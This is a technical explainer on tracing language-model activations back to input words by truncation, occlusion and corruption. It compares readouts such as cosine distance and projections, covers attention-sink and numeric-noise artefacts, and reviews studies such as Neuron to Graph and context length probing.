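# Tracing a language model's activation to words: truncation, occlusion and corruption compared

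## Activations, words and the score that links them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, the network computes a long series of vectors, or lists of numbers, called activations. These must contain any information the model has computed about the text so far, such as the topic, who did what or which word would fit next, but nobody can read that information directly from the numbers. One way to learn what an activation depends on is to change the words of the text, run the model again and measure how much the activation changes.

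Researchers trace an activation to words in three main ways. Truncation removes every word on one side of a cut, and the researcher moves the cut along the text. Occlusion removes one word or short span, or replaces it with an uninformative filler, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Corruption replaces the word with another token or random noise. Each method gives every word a score, and the scores for the same activation can differ considerably between methods. Interpreting these scores requires a few definitions that the methods share.

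### What an activation is

A model does not work on words as such. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token the model looks up a vector, the token's embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a series of additions. Every token position has a running vector, its residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer of the network then adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from other positions, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further computation on that one position. Writing x(t, l) for the vector at position t after layer l, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

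m(t, l) = x(t, l−1) + attention[x(1, l−1), …, x(t, l−1)]

x(t, l) = m(t, l) + feedforward[m(t, l)]

The vector x(t, l) is the activation at layer l and position t.

The list inside the attention brackets stops at t. In a model that generates text from left to right, attention at a given position draws only on that position and earlier ones. The embedding at t depends on token t alone. After one layer, the vector at t depends on tokens 1 to t. The second layer builds its vector at t out of first-layer vectors that themselves depend on nothing later than t, and the same holds all the way up the stack. So if a researcher changes a word after position t, the activation at t stays as it was, and an attribution map for it needs only the words at or before t. (Models such as BERT, an older Google model whose attention runs in both directions, lack this property.)

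The model's equations don't require an activation to represent the word at its own position. The vector at a comma may hold a good deal of information about a name forty words back. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a web viewer for parts of activations. The viewer highlights influential tokens because the information sometimes comes from far away in the text.

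### Building an attribution map

The researcher picks a layer and a token, called the read position, and runs the model on the original text to get the activation there, a. The researcher then perturbs word i, runs the model again and records the new activation, a′, at the same layer and token. A readout is a number computed from the activation, or from the two activations together, and the word's score is how much the readout changes. The scores for all the words make up the attribution map.

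Bau Lab's *Week 7* teaching notes give the simplest version of the method, which scores each token by its effect on the model's output. The model first runs on the full text and assigns some next word a probability p. It then runs with token i removed or masked and assigns the same word a probability pᵢ. The token's score is p − pᵢ, so scoring a text of n tokens takes n extra runs. Replacing the probability with a number taken from an activation gives each token a score for that activation.

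The comparison has to use the same token each time, even if its position in the sequence changes. Deleting two earlier tokens makes the fortieth token the thirty-eighth, so a script that still reads position 40 will compare the activations of two different tokens.

An attribution map shows which changes to a text affect the activation at a chosen position. It is made by trying many changes, one at a time, and measuring at that position. Some published comparisons of activations look similar but are closer to the reverse. In *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026) ran BERT on "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" and on a version with a walk at the beach, then measured how far each token's layer-8 vector moved. Measuring every position after a single change shows how far that change spreads through the sentence.

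### Four readouts

Most of the choice in building a map lies in the readout. Four are common.

| Readout | Score for a word | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 1 − cos(a, a′), where cos(a, a′) = a·a′ / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖) | 0 to 2 |
| Squared distance | ‖a − a′‖², the sum of the squared changes in every entry | 0 upwards |
| One neuron's value | n − n′ | positive or negative |
| Projection onto a direction u of length 1 | a·u − a′·u | positive or negative |

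Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value inside the feed-forward block, just after the block's non-linear function. The model computes neurons from the entries of the residual stream, which are not themselves called neurons.

The first two rows are more alike than they look. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖a − a′‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖a′‖² − 2 a·a′

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms are 1 each and a·a′ is the cosine, so

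‖a − a′‖² = 2(1 − cos(a, a′))

On unit-length vectors, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two readouts rank the words of a text identically. For example, two such vectors with cosine 0.919 are about 23 degrees apart, with a cosine distance of 0.081 and a squared distance of 2 × 0.081 = 0.162. This matters in practice because some research first rescales every activation to length 1. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do so in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, where they train a pair of models to put an activation into words and rebuild it from those words, with squared distance as the measure of error.

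Without the rescaling, squared distance also picks up changes in length:

‖a − a′‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖a′‖)² + 2 ‖a‖ ‖a′‖ (1 − cos(a, a′))

A perturbation that doubled an activation's length without changing its direction would score zero by cosine distance and ‖a‖² by squared distance. Before choosing between the two measures, the researcher has to decide whether such a perturbation counts as a change in what the activation encodes.

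Cosine scores also need a baseline. Two unrelated activations from the same model usually have a cosine above 0, because a model's activations tend to share a common component. The model card *Qwen2.5-7B NLA Affect AR* describes an experimental model that rebuilds activations of 3,584 entries from written descriptions, with a mean cosine of 0.765 between the rebuilt vector and the true one. The card also scores the rebuilding against a constant guess, the average activation. Together, the two figures imply that a randomly chosen pair of true activations has a cosine of roughly 0.28. For that model and layer, a cosine distance of about 0.7 is therefore typical of activations from unrelated texts, and a word that scores 0.35 has moved the activation about half that distance.

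### What changed at all, and what changed about one concept

A distance measures how much a word changed the whole activation vector, without distinguishing changes in topic, grammar, language or mood. To study one concept, such as positive tone, a researcher supplies a direction that represents it and uses a projection to measure how far the word moved the activation along that direction.

The choice of score can change which word ranks highest. Suppose an activation had only two entries, topic and tone, and a restaurant review produced (3, 4). Deleting "pizza" gives (0, 4), and deleting "delicious" gives (3, 2). By squared distance, "pizza" scores 9 and "delicious" scores 4, but by projection onto the tone entry, "pizza" scores 0 and "delicious" scores 2. Both maps are correct, but someone who used only the distances to find out why the model took the review to be favourable would wrongly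 pick "pizza".

In a real activation the imbalance can be far greater. Squared distance is the sum of the squared changes along any complete set of perpendicular directions. Such a set contains thousands of directions, so a concept can change decisively and still contribute almost nothing to the total. The drawback of a projection is that somebody has to find the direction first. If that direction mixes tone with formality, the resulting map will mix them too, and nothing in the map will reveal it.

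A readout can also fall between these two. The viewer in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* uses cosine similarity, but only within one subspace, a set of directions that the method has separated from the rest. A popular readout at the model's output is the gap between its scores for two candidate next words, which is nearly a projection. The model scores each word by multiplying the last layer's activation by a fixed vector for that word, so the gap depends on a single direction, apart from a final rescaling.

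The map also depends on the layer. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) followed the mildest one-token substitutions through a network and found that their effect tended to grow from layer to layer, except at the last. *TokDrift* (2025), which studied models that read program code, found the opposite trend. It changed the naming style or the spacing of code and compared activations at the rewritten spot itself. Their cosine similarity was near 0 at the input layer, where the tokens were different, and rose in later layers. I would not call these results contradictory, since a score depends on the layer and the read position as much as on the word.

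### From token scores to word scores

People want scores for words, but a model processes tokens, and a tokenizer may split a long or rare word into three or four of them. The cleanest solution is to perturb all of a word's tokens together, which takes one run per word and avoids leaving a nonsense fragment. A researcher who has only token scores must combine them, and the choice of rule can change the ranking. Suppose a three-token word has scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, and a one-token word nearby has 0.08. The long word ranks first by the sum (0.15) or the maximum (0.10) but second by the mean (0.05). Sums favour words that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. When the scores are distances, a sum can also overstate a word's effect, because two tokens may push the activation in opposite directions, and the joint change is then smaller than either score suggests.

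When the word at the read position is split into several tokens, the activation is usually read at the last one, because only that token's activation can draw on all the others. *TokDrift* reads the last token for the same reason.

Many tools also normalize the scores, dividing each by the total for the text before displaying it. This helps users compare words within one text but hides the size of the effect, so a text in which one word changed the activation enormously can look the same as one in which no word changed it much. In the viewer from *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, the normalized scores are usually spread over so many tokens that the highlights become invisible, so users have an option to scale them up.

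### Origins: the omission score and representation erasure

The idea is about as old as the modern use of neural networks for language. In February 2016 Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, introduced what they called the omission score. Their networks were recurrent, meaning that they took in a sentence one word at a time and updated a single vector as they went, and the vector at the end-of-sentence symbol stood for the whole sentence. The score of a word is the cosine distance between that vector for the full sentence and for the sentence without the word:

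omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h_end(S), h_end(S without word i))

The score for "black" in "the black dog is running" came from comparing the full sentence with "the dog is running". This method already produces an attribution map of an activation, with a fixed read position and a whole-vector readout.

The journal version (Kádár and colleagues, 2017, in *Computational Linguistics*) shows how much the word scores depend on the network. In a network trained to predict the picture matching the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", "baby" and "bed" had high scores and "laptop" a slight one. With "baby" removed, the picture that best fitted the network's prediction showed a grown man lying on a bed. The scores were much flatter in a second network, which shared its word embeddings with the first but was trained to predict the next word. Over the captions of 5,000 images,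 the picture network was sensitive mainly to nouns, while the next-word networks were relatively more sensitive to words with a grammatical function. Retrieving pictures is a useful addition because it gives some idea of what changed in the vector, which the cosine alone cannot.

Later in 2016 Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, generalised the operation. They erased input words, but also single entries of word vectors and hidden units inside the network, by setting them to zero. Their readout was the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and their score was the relative change in it:

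importance = (loss without the word − loss with it) / loss with it

The paper prints the formula with the two losses in the opposite order, but only the order here fits its tables. On film reviews labelled by sentiment, the word with the highest average score in the paper's most accurate network was "masterpiece", at 104.

### Negative scores

Li and colleagues found some scores below zero, meaning that the network did better without the word. The lowest was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a review labelled negative. Erasing that word cut the loss by 90 percent, which would raise a probability of 10 percent for the correct label to about 79 percent. Other cases included "shame" in a favourable review of a film that evokes shame, and "enjoying" in a complaint that the writer should have been enjoying the film. Li and colleagues recommended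 listing such words to find errors. The examples support this, since most involve a word of clear sentiment in a sentence that cancels or reverses it.

"Better" and "worse" apply there only because the readout was tied to a correct answer. For a neuron or a projection, a negative score means only that the number rises when the word is removed. Distances are never negative, so two words that push a concept in opposite directions may get the same distance, and only a signed readout will distinguish them.

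A score of zero needs more careful interpretation than a negative one, because a word can score close to zero while the model makes full use of it. This can happen when another word supplies the same information, or when the word matters only in combination with a second one. The standard reading, given by Ferrando and colleagues, doesn't allow for these cases, since it holds that a token has no influence if removing it leaves the output unchanged.

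### The noise floor

A score slightly above zero may come from rounding alone, because computers round as they add and the result can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used to run language models. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added together first, their sum is just over half the gap, so adding it to 1 gives 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, the result stays at 1 because each is less than half the gap.

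The order of addition is mostly outside the researcher's control. Software that serves language models processes texts in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums. The resulting small differences pass from layer to layer and can grow. Yuan and colleagues show two runs in which a model, given the same text, assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 percent as the next word in one run and 46.64 percent in the other. An attribution map with that probability as its readout could show an effect of three percentage points for a word that had no effect.

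They also ran models under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. The generated answers were very long, and one early difference can change the rest of an answer, so these figures overstate the noise in a single activation read from a fixed text. Computing in 32 bits where possible is still the remedy for that noise.

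Attribution experiments are prone to this problem. An experimenter will naturally run the original text alone and the fifty perturbed copies together, so every comparison mixes the effect of a missing word with the effect of a different batch. Running the original again among the copies gives the noise floor, which is the score a text gets when nothing has changed. Scores near or below it should count as zero. In a left-to-right model, the words after the read position provide a second check without extra work, because any score they receive must be noise. These checks matter most for whole-vector distances. Noise in a signed readout tends to cancel over repeated runs, but a distance is never negative, so noise can only give an unimportant word a positive score.

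When the readout is random by design, the formula for the score can account for the noise. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) does this for models whose activations can't be accessed. It samples forty replies to the original prompt and forty to the perturbed one, turns each reply into a vector, and computes the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the two groups minus the average distance within each group. If the perturbed word made no difference, the terms nearly cancel. With forty replies per prompt, they leave a remainder of about a twentieth of the typical distance between two replies, because the averages within each group include every reply's zero distance from itself.

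### Three meanings of "where"

Readers of an attribution map may conclude that the information "is" in the high-scoring words. That can mean three different things, and an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has all of them. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and looked at the activation on the line break after it. Their verbalizer, the model that puts activations into words, described a verse likely to be about a rabbit. Claude had not yet written the second line, which would end in "rabbit".

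One question is which words of the prompt made the model think of a rabbit. "Carrot" and "grab it" are the obvious candidates, and the way to test them is to perturb the prompt. A second question is at which positions and layers the model represents the rabbit. The line break is at least part of the answer, although it contributes no meaning of its own. A third is which words of the written description convey the rabbit, meaning that a second model needs them to rebuild the activation.

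Bau Lab's overview of methods separates the first two questions, which are easy to confuse. Input attribution addresses which inputs matter, and probes (small classifiers trained on activations) address what information is encoded. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran both kinds of experiment on the same task in *Copying Before Suppression*. Their prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Their readout was the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. Early in training, small Pythia models (open models released with snapshots of their training) preferred the repeated name. Replacing the second "John" with a third name raised the readout by 1.08 on average over nine training runs. This shows that the models were sensitive to the repetition but, as Dahiya and Blondin point out, not where or how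 they used it.

Dahiya and Blondin left the text unchanged and overwrote the activation at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 of a 160-million-parameter model. The readout went from −0.753 to +0.200. In the fully trained model, the same operation took it from +3.790 to −0.333, so the state at that position had gone from harmful to essential during training. Overwriting it with random numbers of matching size had almost the same effect in both cases. The experiment therefore shows that something at that position matters, but not whether it is the name itself, its repetition or something else.

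The repetition also shows why the first two questions can have different answers. The fact that "John" occurs twice depends on both occurrences, and a left-to-right model can represent it only from the second one onward. A map of input words can mark both occurrences without showing at which position or layer the model combined them.

The third question is about the words in the description. The researcher deletes or replaces some of them, has the second model rebuild the activation from the edited description, and scores each word by how much worse or different the result is. The prompt stays the same, and the model that produced the activation does not run again. A high score for "rabbit" means that the rebuilt activation depends on that word in the description. Testing whether the original activation depended on "carrot" in the prompt requires a separate experiment on the prompt.

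## Truncation: cutting the text away from one end

Truncation removes words from the front of a text one at a time, while the read position stays on the same word. For a text of t words with the read position on the last, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the whole text and record the readout at word t. Call it R(1), because the text starts at word 1.
2. Delete word 1, run the model again and record the readout at the same word. This is R(2).
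3. Repeat until only word t is left, which gives R(t).
4. Score each word by the step that its removal caused: s(k) = R(k) − R(k+1).

The scores add up exactly to the total change, because every reading between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

s(1) + s(2) + … + s(t−1) = [R(1) − R(2)] + [R(2) − R(3)] + … + [R(t−1) − R(t)] = R(1) − R(t)

The scores form a telescoping sum. If a neuron's readings are 8, 8, 3, 4 and 1 as a five-word text gets shorter, the first four words score 0, 5, −1 and 3. These add up to 7, the difference between the first reading and the last. The fifth word has no score because truncation never removes it.

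Because the word scores add up, a researcher with a long text can cut ten words at a time, and each block's score will equal the sum of the ten word scores it replaces. The sum also helps to expose faulty readings. An error in R(k) alone shifts s(k−1) and s(k) by the same amount in opposite directions, so neighbouring scores that are similar in size but opposite in sign suggest a problem with one run.

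This scheme works directly for neuron values and projections. To score words by distance, the researcher measures how far each shortened text's activation is from the original text's activation. A word's score is the increase in that distance when the word is cut. Adding up the distances between successive activations would not work, because if one cut moves the activation away and the next moves it back, the two distances add up to more than the net change.

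### Each score depends on the words that follow

The texts used for R(k) and R(k+1) differ only in whether they include word k. Both contain all the later words and none of the earlier ones, so s(k) is the effect of word k in that context. Removing the words in a different order can change each word's share of the total, but not the total itself.

Suppose a text mentions Paris twice and is truncated from the start. Cutting the first mention changes the readout little because the second still names the city, so nearly all of the drop comes when the second is cut. Truncation therefore assigns most of the effect to the later of two redundant words. If the readout needs both words together, truncation assigns the effect to the earlier one, because once that word is gone, cutting the later one changes nothing further.

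*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a case of this kind involving a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, most of them zero on any given token. The feature stayed at zero throughout a scan of a vocabulary and became active only when the context included "Despite". Truncation would give "Despite" the full score, although the feature may also need a suitable word after it.

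If R(k) is still close to R(1), the truncation curve shows that the words from k onwards are enough to produce the readout. The earlier words may contain the same information, and some of the later words may contribute nothing. To find out whether a particular word is necessary, the researcher has to remove that word alone.

A step can also have the opposite sign from the total. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) varied the length of a repetitive passage before a target word. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, cutting the passage from 30 repetitions to 5 raised the target's probability by 6.3 percentage points on average. Some increase was guaranteed because the probability peaked at 5 repetitions, but 6.3 points is large enough to matter. If a curve rises and then falls as the text gets shorter, the total change can be near zero even though the individual steps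 are large.

### Growing the text from the front, and cutting after the read position

A researcher can also build the text up from the front, and must then choose where to read the activation. If they always read it at the last word, one run on the full text is enough, because in a left-to-right model the activation at word 10 doesn't depend on word 11. But the resulting curve compares activations at different words, so it shows how far into the text a piece of information becomes available rather than what a single activation depends on.

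The alternative is to keep word t at the end and insert words 1, 2, 3 and so on before it. This gives a proper attribution map with its own telescoping sum. Each score now depends on the words before it, so the first mention of Paris gets the credit instead of the second. The drawback is the gap in the text, since word 3 stands directly before word t and the result rarely makes sense. (Growing from the front is more natural for a written description of an activation, where the opening sentences can stand alone.)

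In a left-to-right model, cutting words after the read position doesn't change the activation, because the activation doesn't depend on later words. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, it would change the activation, and a researcher could make a second map by cutting from that end.

### Neuron to Graph: the shortest text that fires a neuron

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used truncation to work out what individual neurons respond to. They studied a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. For each neuron, an online resource called Neuroscope supplied the 20 training examples that activate it most, all 1,024 tokens long. Most of the text in an example is irrelevant to the neuron, so they first trimmed each one.

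The method finds the token with the highest activation, which Foote and colleagues call the pivot, and discards everything after it. Starting from the pivot alone, it adds the preceding tokens one at a time, running the model after each addition. It stops when

activation on the pivot in the short text / activation on the pivot in the full text ≥ 0.5

Foote and colleagues chose the threshold of one half empirically, and a different threshold gives a different text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) cut text from the beginning of prompts for a similar purpose but required the shortened prompts to keep 80 percent of the activation. It also used the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so the position where it measured the activation could change as the prompt got shorter.

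Adding tokens leftwards from the pivot produces the same shortened texts as deleting them from the front, in reverse order, but the two procedures can stop at different lengths. Suppose the neuron reaches 60 percent of its original activation with five tokens, 40 percent with six and 90 percent with seven, and stays above 50 percent with more. If the threshold is 50 percent, adding tokens stops at five, while deleting them stops at seven because removing one more would take the activation below the threshold. Only adding tokens always finds the shortest text that meets the threshold.

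After trimming, the method masks the remaining tokens one by one to see which matter and swaps in similar words proposed by a small BERT-type model. It then merges the results into a graph that predicts when the neuron will fire. Foote and colleagues built each graph from 10 of the 20 examples and tested it on the other 10. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half the highest value they had found for it in the training data.

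They compared the graphs with two lookup tables made from the same examples. One stores single tokens, and the other stores each token with the five before it. In the results below, precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that the method predicted, and F1 combines the two.

| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
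| 0 (first) | Single-token table | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 0 (first) | Table with five preceding tokens | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 5 (last) | Neuron to Graph | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 5 (last) | Single-token table | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 5 (last) | Table with five preceding tokens | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The graphs had the best F1 in all six layers, but by the last layer most of their predicted firings were wrong. These figures measure the whole method, and without a version that skips the trimming, there is no way to tell how much truncation contributed. The test texts also came from each neuron's strongest examples, so the results reveal little about weaker activations.

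The most direct evidence about truncation comes from Foote and colleagues' "activation trajectories", which track a neuron's activation as the text is truncated. Averaged over 100 neurons per layer, activation fell smoothly as context was removed, and it fell more slowly in later layers, whose neurons need more context. The activations of single neurons instead jumped at particular tokens. One neuron in layer 4 responded to "category: reptiles" close to the pivot, and its activation then jumped wherever "idae" came into the text, at varying distances. ("Idae" ends the scientific names of animal families, such as Gekkonidae, the geckos.) An average curve can therefore suggest a gradual dependence on context that hardly any single neuron has.

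### Context length probing

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, applied the same idea to a model's predictions. Their readout is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the distribution over next words given the full context and q the one given only the last c tokens, then

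D(c) = sum over all words w of p(w) × log[ p(w) / q(w) ]

D is zero when the shorter context gives the same prediction as the full one. A context token's score is D without the token minus D with it, with all later tokens present in both cases. (The context lengths in the paper's printed formula are one too small, which shifts every score by one token.) The scores telescope, so their sum is the value of D when only the last token is left.

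In one example, a barn owl swoops into a dining room and a guest is "mortally afraid of birds". As the context was extended backwards from "birds", some of the largest improvements came when "owl" and "swoop" were added. Cífka and Liutkus warn against concluding that such a word is important in isolation. A high score means the word matters given the text after it, perhaps because it adds something the later text lacks. They also note that scores can be negative.

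A full set of maps for a document of N tokens takes only N runs, one from each starting point. Each run gives a prediction at every position in its segment, with a different amount of context at each, so together the runs cover every position and every context length. The same holds for activations. The experiments still took 318 days of processor-core time, including debugging and discarded runs, for eight documents with 20,672 tokens in all.

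On those documents, three models of the GPT-2 generation gained mostly from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens, and the average size of a score was roughly inversely proportional to distance. The largest model, GPT-J, stopped improving on most types of word at 16 to 64 tokens. Proper names were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but GPT-J kept improving on them as the context grew, and at 162 tokens it began to predict them better than ordinary nouns. This fits the idea that predicting a name often depends on an earlier mention far back in the text.

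### How far back models use their context

Before anyone scored single words in this way, researchers used truncation to measure how much context a model uses on average. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) gave a recurrent network only the last n tokens and found how large n had to be for perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) to come within one or two percent of its full-context value. It took about 150 tokens on newspaper text and 250 on Wikipedia. For determiners such as "the", the last 10 were enough, while rare words needed more than 200.

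Khandelwal and colleagues noted that their losses were upper bounds, because the network had never trained on damaged contexts. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) addressed this in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* by training a new model for each kind of damage. Deleting everything except nouns from the more distant context removed only 20 percent of the information that this context had supplied for predicting the next 256 tokens. When they applied such deletions to an already trained model, its predictions suffered much more. So part of the damage in a test without retraining occurs because the model wasn't trained on such input.

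Retraining changes the activations being studied, though, so it does not solve the problem for attribution. A truncation map shows how an existing model responds to a shortened text, including its response to the text's unfamiliar form.

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the most recent tokens a model needs to predict the next one correctly, with a probability at least 20 percentage points above the runner-up's. They tested three recent models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on texts of up to 7,000 tokens, keeping only cases that the model got right with the full context. In 75 to 80 percent of these cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

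In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the average prediction on web text kept improving as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. Three of their four models agreed closely at these lengths. This is compatible with Vakilian and colleagues' result because the two studies use different readouts. Vakilian and colleagues count only the context needed to give the right word a clear lead, while the average loss also falls with any further rise in that word's probability. When they instead required the whole distribution over next words to stay very close to the original, the necessary contexts became longer and more varied.

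In attribution, the length of a "sufficient" stretch of text depends on the readout and the threshold. Keeping a whole activation within a set distance of the original is likely to take more text than predicting the correct next word, because the activation can change without changing that word.

### What else a cut changes

Each cut removes a word and also gives the text a new beginning, which may fall in the middle of a sentence and leave a verb without its subject. Cífka and Liutkus argue that this matters little for models like GPT-2, whose developers join documents together and split the result into fixed-length pieces, so training texts often start midway. The argument is weaker for models trained on complete documents. Cutting only at sentence boundaries avoids fragments but gives only one score per sentence. A researcher who needs word scores can at least check whether a jump coincides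 with an awkward opening.

Removing the first word also changes the position numbers of the rest, so word 2 becomes word 1, and so on. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position number, so renumbering changes the input at every remaining token. Many newer models use rotary encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between two tokens. Cutting from the front does not change the distances between the remaining tokens.

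Vakilian and colleagues avoided renumbering. They gave the model the full text and blocked attention to the words they wanted to remove, so the others kept their original positions. The block has to apply at every remaining position and every layer. If it applies only at the read position, word 12 still picks up information from the blocked word 3, and the read position can get that information from word 12.

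### The first token

The most serious artefact involves the first token. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere. In many models it goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80 percent of the attention in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a typical prompt goes to the start token, a special marker that precedes the text.

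In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to save memory by letting Llama-2-13B keep only the stored vectors of the most recent 1,024 tokens as it read a book. This removed the sink, and perplexity rose to 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 with the first four tokens back in memory and 5.60 with four line breaks in their place, so the content of those tokens hardly mattered.

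This differs from ordinary truncation because the later tokens' vectors came from a run in which the sink was present. When Xiao and colleagues recomputed everything from the recent tokens alone, the model worked well, probably because the first remaining token takes over as the sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in Llama 3.1 8B. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives its attention output a recognisable form. Within two layers, the model turns that output into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the word was.

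Models differ in how well they cope without their start token:

- Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which the start token always came first. Removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which takes perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. A model trained without this fixed start token barely changed.
- Peng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B formed a new sink by the third layer. In Mistral-7B the sink almost vanished, yet the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39.
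- In Google's Gemma models, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found worse perplexity without the start token. Barbero and colleagues also found that changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the activations of Gemma 7B much more when the start token was missing.

The Gemma result means that losing the start token can inflate the attribution scores of ordinary words. Keeping the start token in every version of the text and cutting only after it avoids this problem.

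Some models, including Qwen and Pythia, have no start token, so every cut makes a new word the sink. This can shift credit to the word before the one that matters. If "owl" is the important word and "barn" comes just before it, cutting "barn" puts "owl" in first position, where the model overwrites much of its content. Part of the drop that belongs to "owl" is then credited to "barn". The problem is worse for the last reading, R(t), because the word at the read position is the sink. Its activation is unusually long, so a squared distance can become very large for a reason unrelated to the missing words.

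One way round this is to put the same neutral token, such as a line break, before every version of the text, including the full one. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with line breaks suggests that almost any token will do. The added token may slightly change the original activation, so the researcher should measure that change before making the map. Xiao and colleagues also renumbered the tokens after each removal, because their streams were far longer than the texts the models were trained on. For a text of normal length, keeping the original numbers avoids changing the remaining tokens' positions with each cut.

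Some newer designs may not need this precaution. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that allows an attention head to output almost nothing, and the resulting models had no attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, although the researchers could not reproduce the effect in their own models of about a million parameters. They also describe Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window that combines such gates with another kind of layer. It uses no position encoding, so truncation does not shift any position numbers. Measurements of the sink in gated models stop at 128,000 tokens, so anyone truncating longer texts will have to measure the first token's share of attention to decide whether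 cutting is safe.

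## Occlusion: blanking out one word at a time

In occlusion, the researcher removes each word of a text in turn, putting it back before removing the next. The researcher runs the model on each shortened copy and scores the missing word by how much the readout at the read position changes. Removing the first word is also the first step of truncation. Kádár and colleagues' omission score is occlusion with cosine distance as the readout.

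A high score means the readout depends on the word even when all the other words are present. A score near zero means only that the other words are enough to produce about the same readout without it. The tutorial for Captum, an attribution library, illustrates this with a prompt about the hobbies of Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. If a model predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, removing one of these facts doesn't change the prediction, because the other is still there.

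Suppose the readout is 8 with one or both facts and 1 with neither. Each fact scores 0, although removing both lowers the readout by 7. If the readout were 8 only with both facts and 1 otherwise, each fact would score 7, and the scores would add up to twice the total drop. Occlusion scores therefore have no fixed sum, unlike truncation scores.

When a word is blanked out, the model can also get the missing information from outside the prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) note in *ContextCite* that a sentence can support a model's answer and still get a low score because the model learned the same fact in training. They also describe an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year came from the prompt, but when writing the second sentence the model can take it from the first. A researcher who reads an activation in the middle of a model's answer should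 therefore expect low scores for words in the prompt.

### Four ways to blank out a word

"Without word i" can mean several things, and each keeps something different fixed.

| Variant | What happens to the word | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It disappears from the text | The other words and their order | Later tokens move up, and the word's neighbours become adjacent |
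| Filler token | A padding, unknown-word or mask token replaces each of its tokens | The number of tokens and their positions | The text contains a token with effects of its own |
| Fixed embedding | Zeros, or the average of all token embeddings, replace its embedding | The number of tokens and their positions | The input contains a vector that matches no token |
| Attention block | It stays in the text, but no later token can attend to it | The text and all positions | The other tokens receive larger shares of attention |

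Deletion is the simplest option and the default for Captum's text templates. Its main drawback, apart from the shift in positions, is that the remaining words can change meaning. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John. The change in the readout then reflects both the removal of the sentence about Charlie and a new claim about John.

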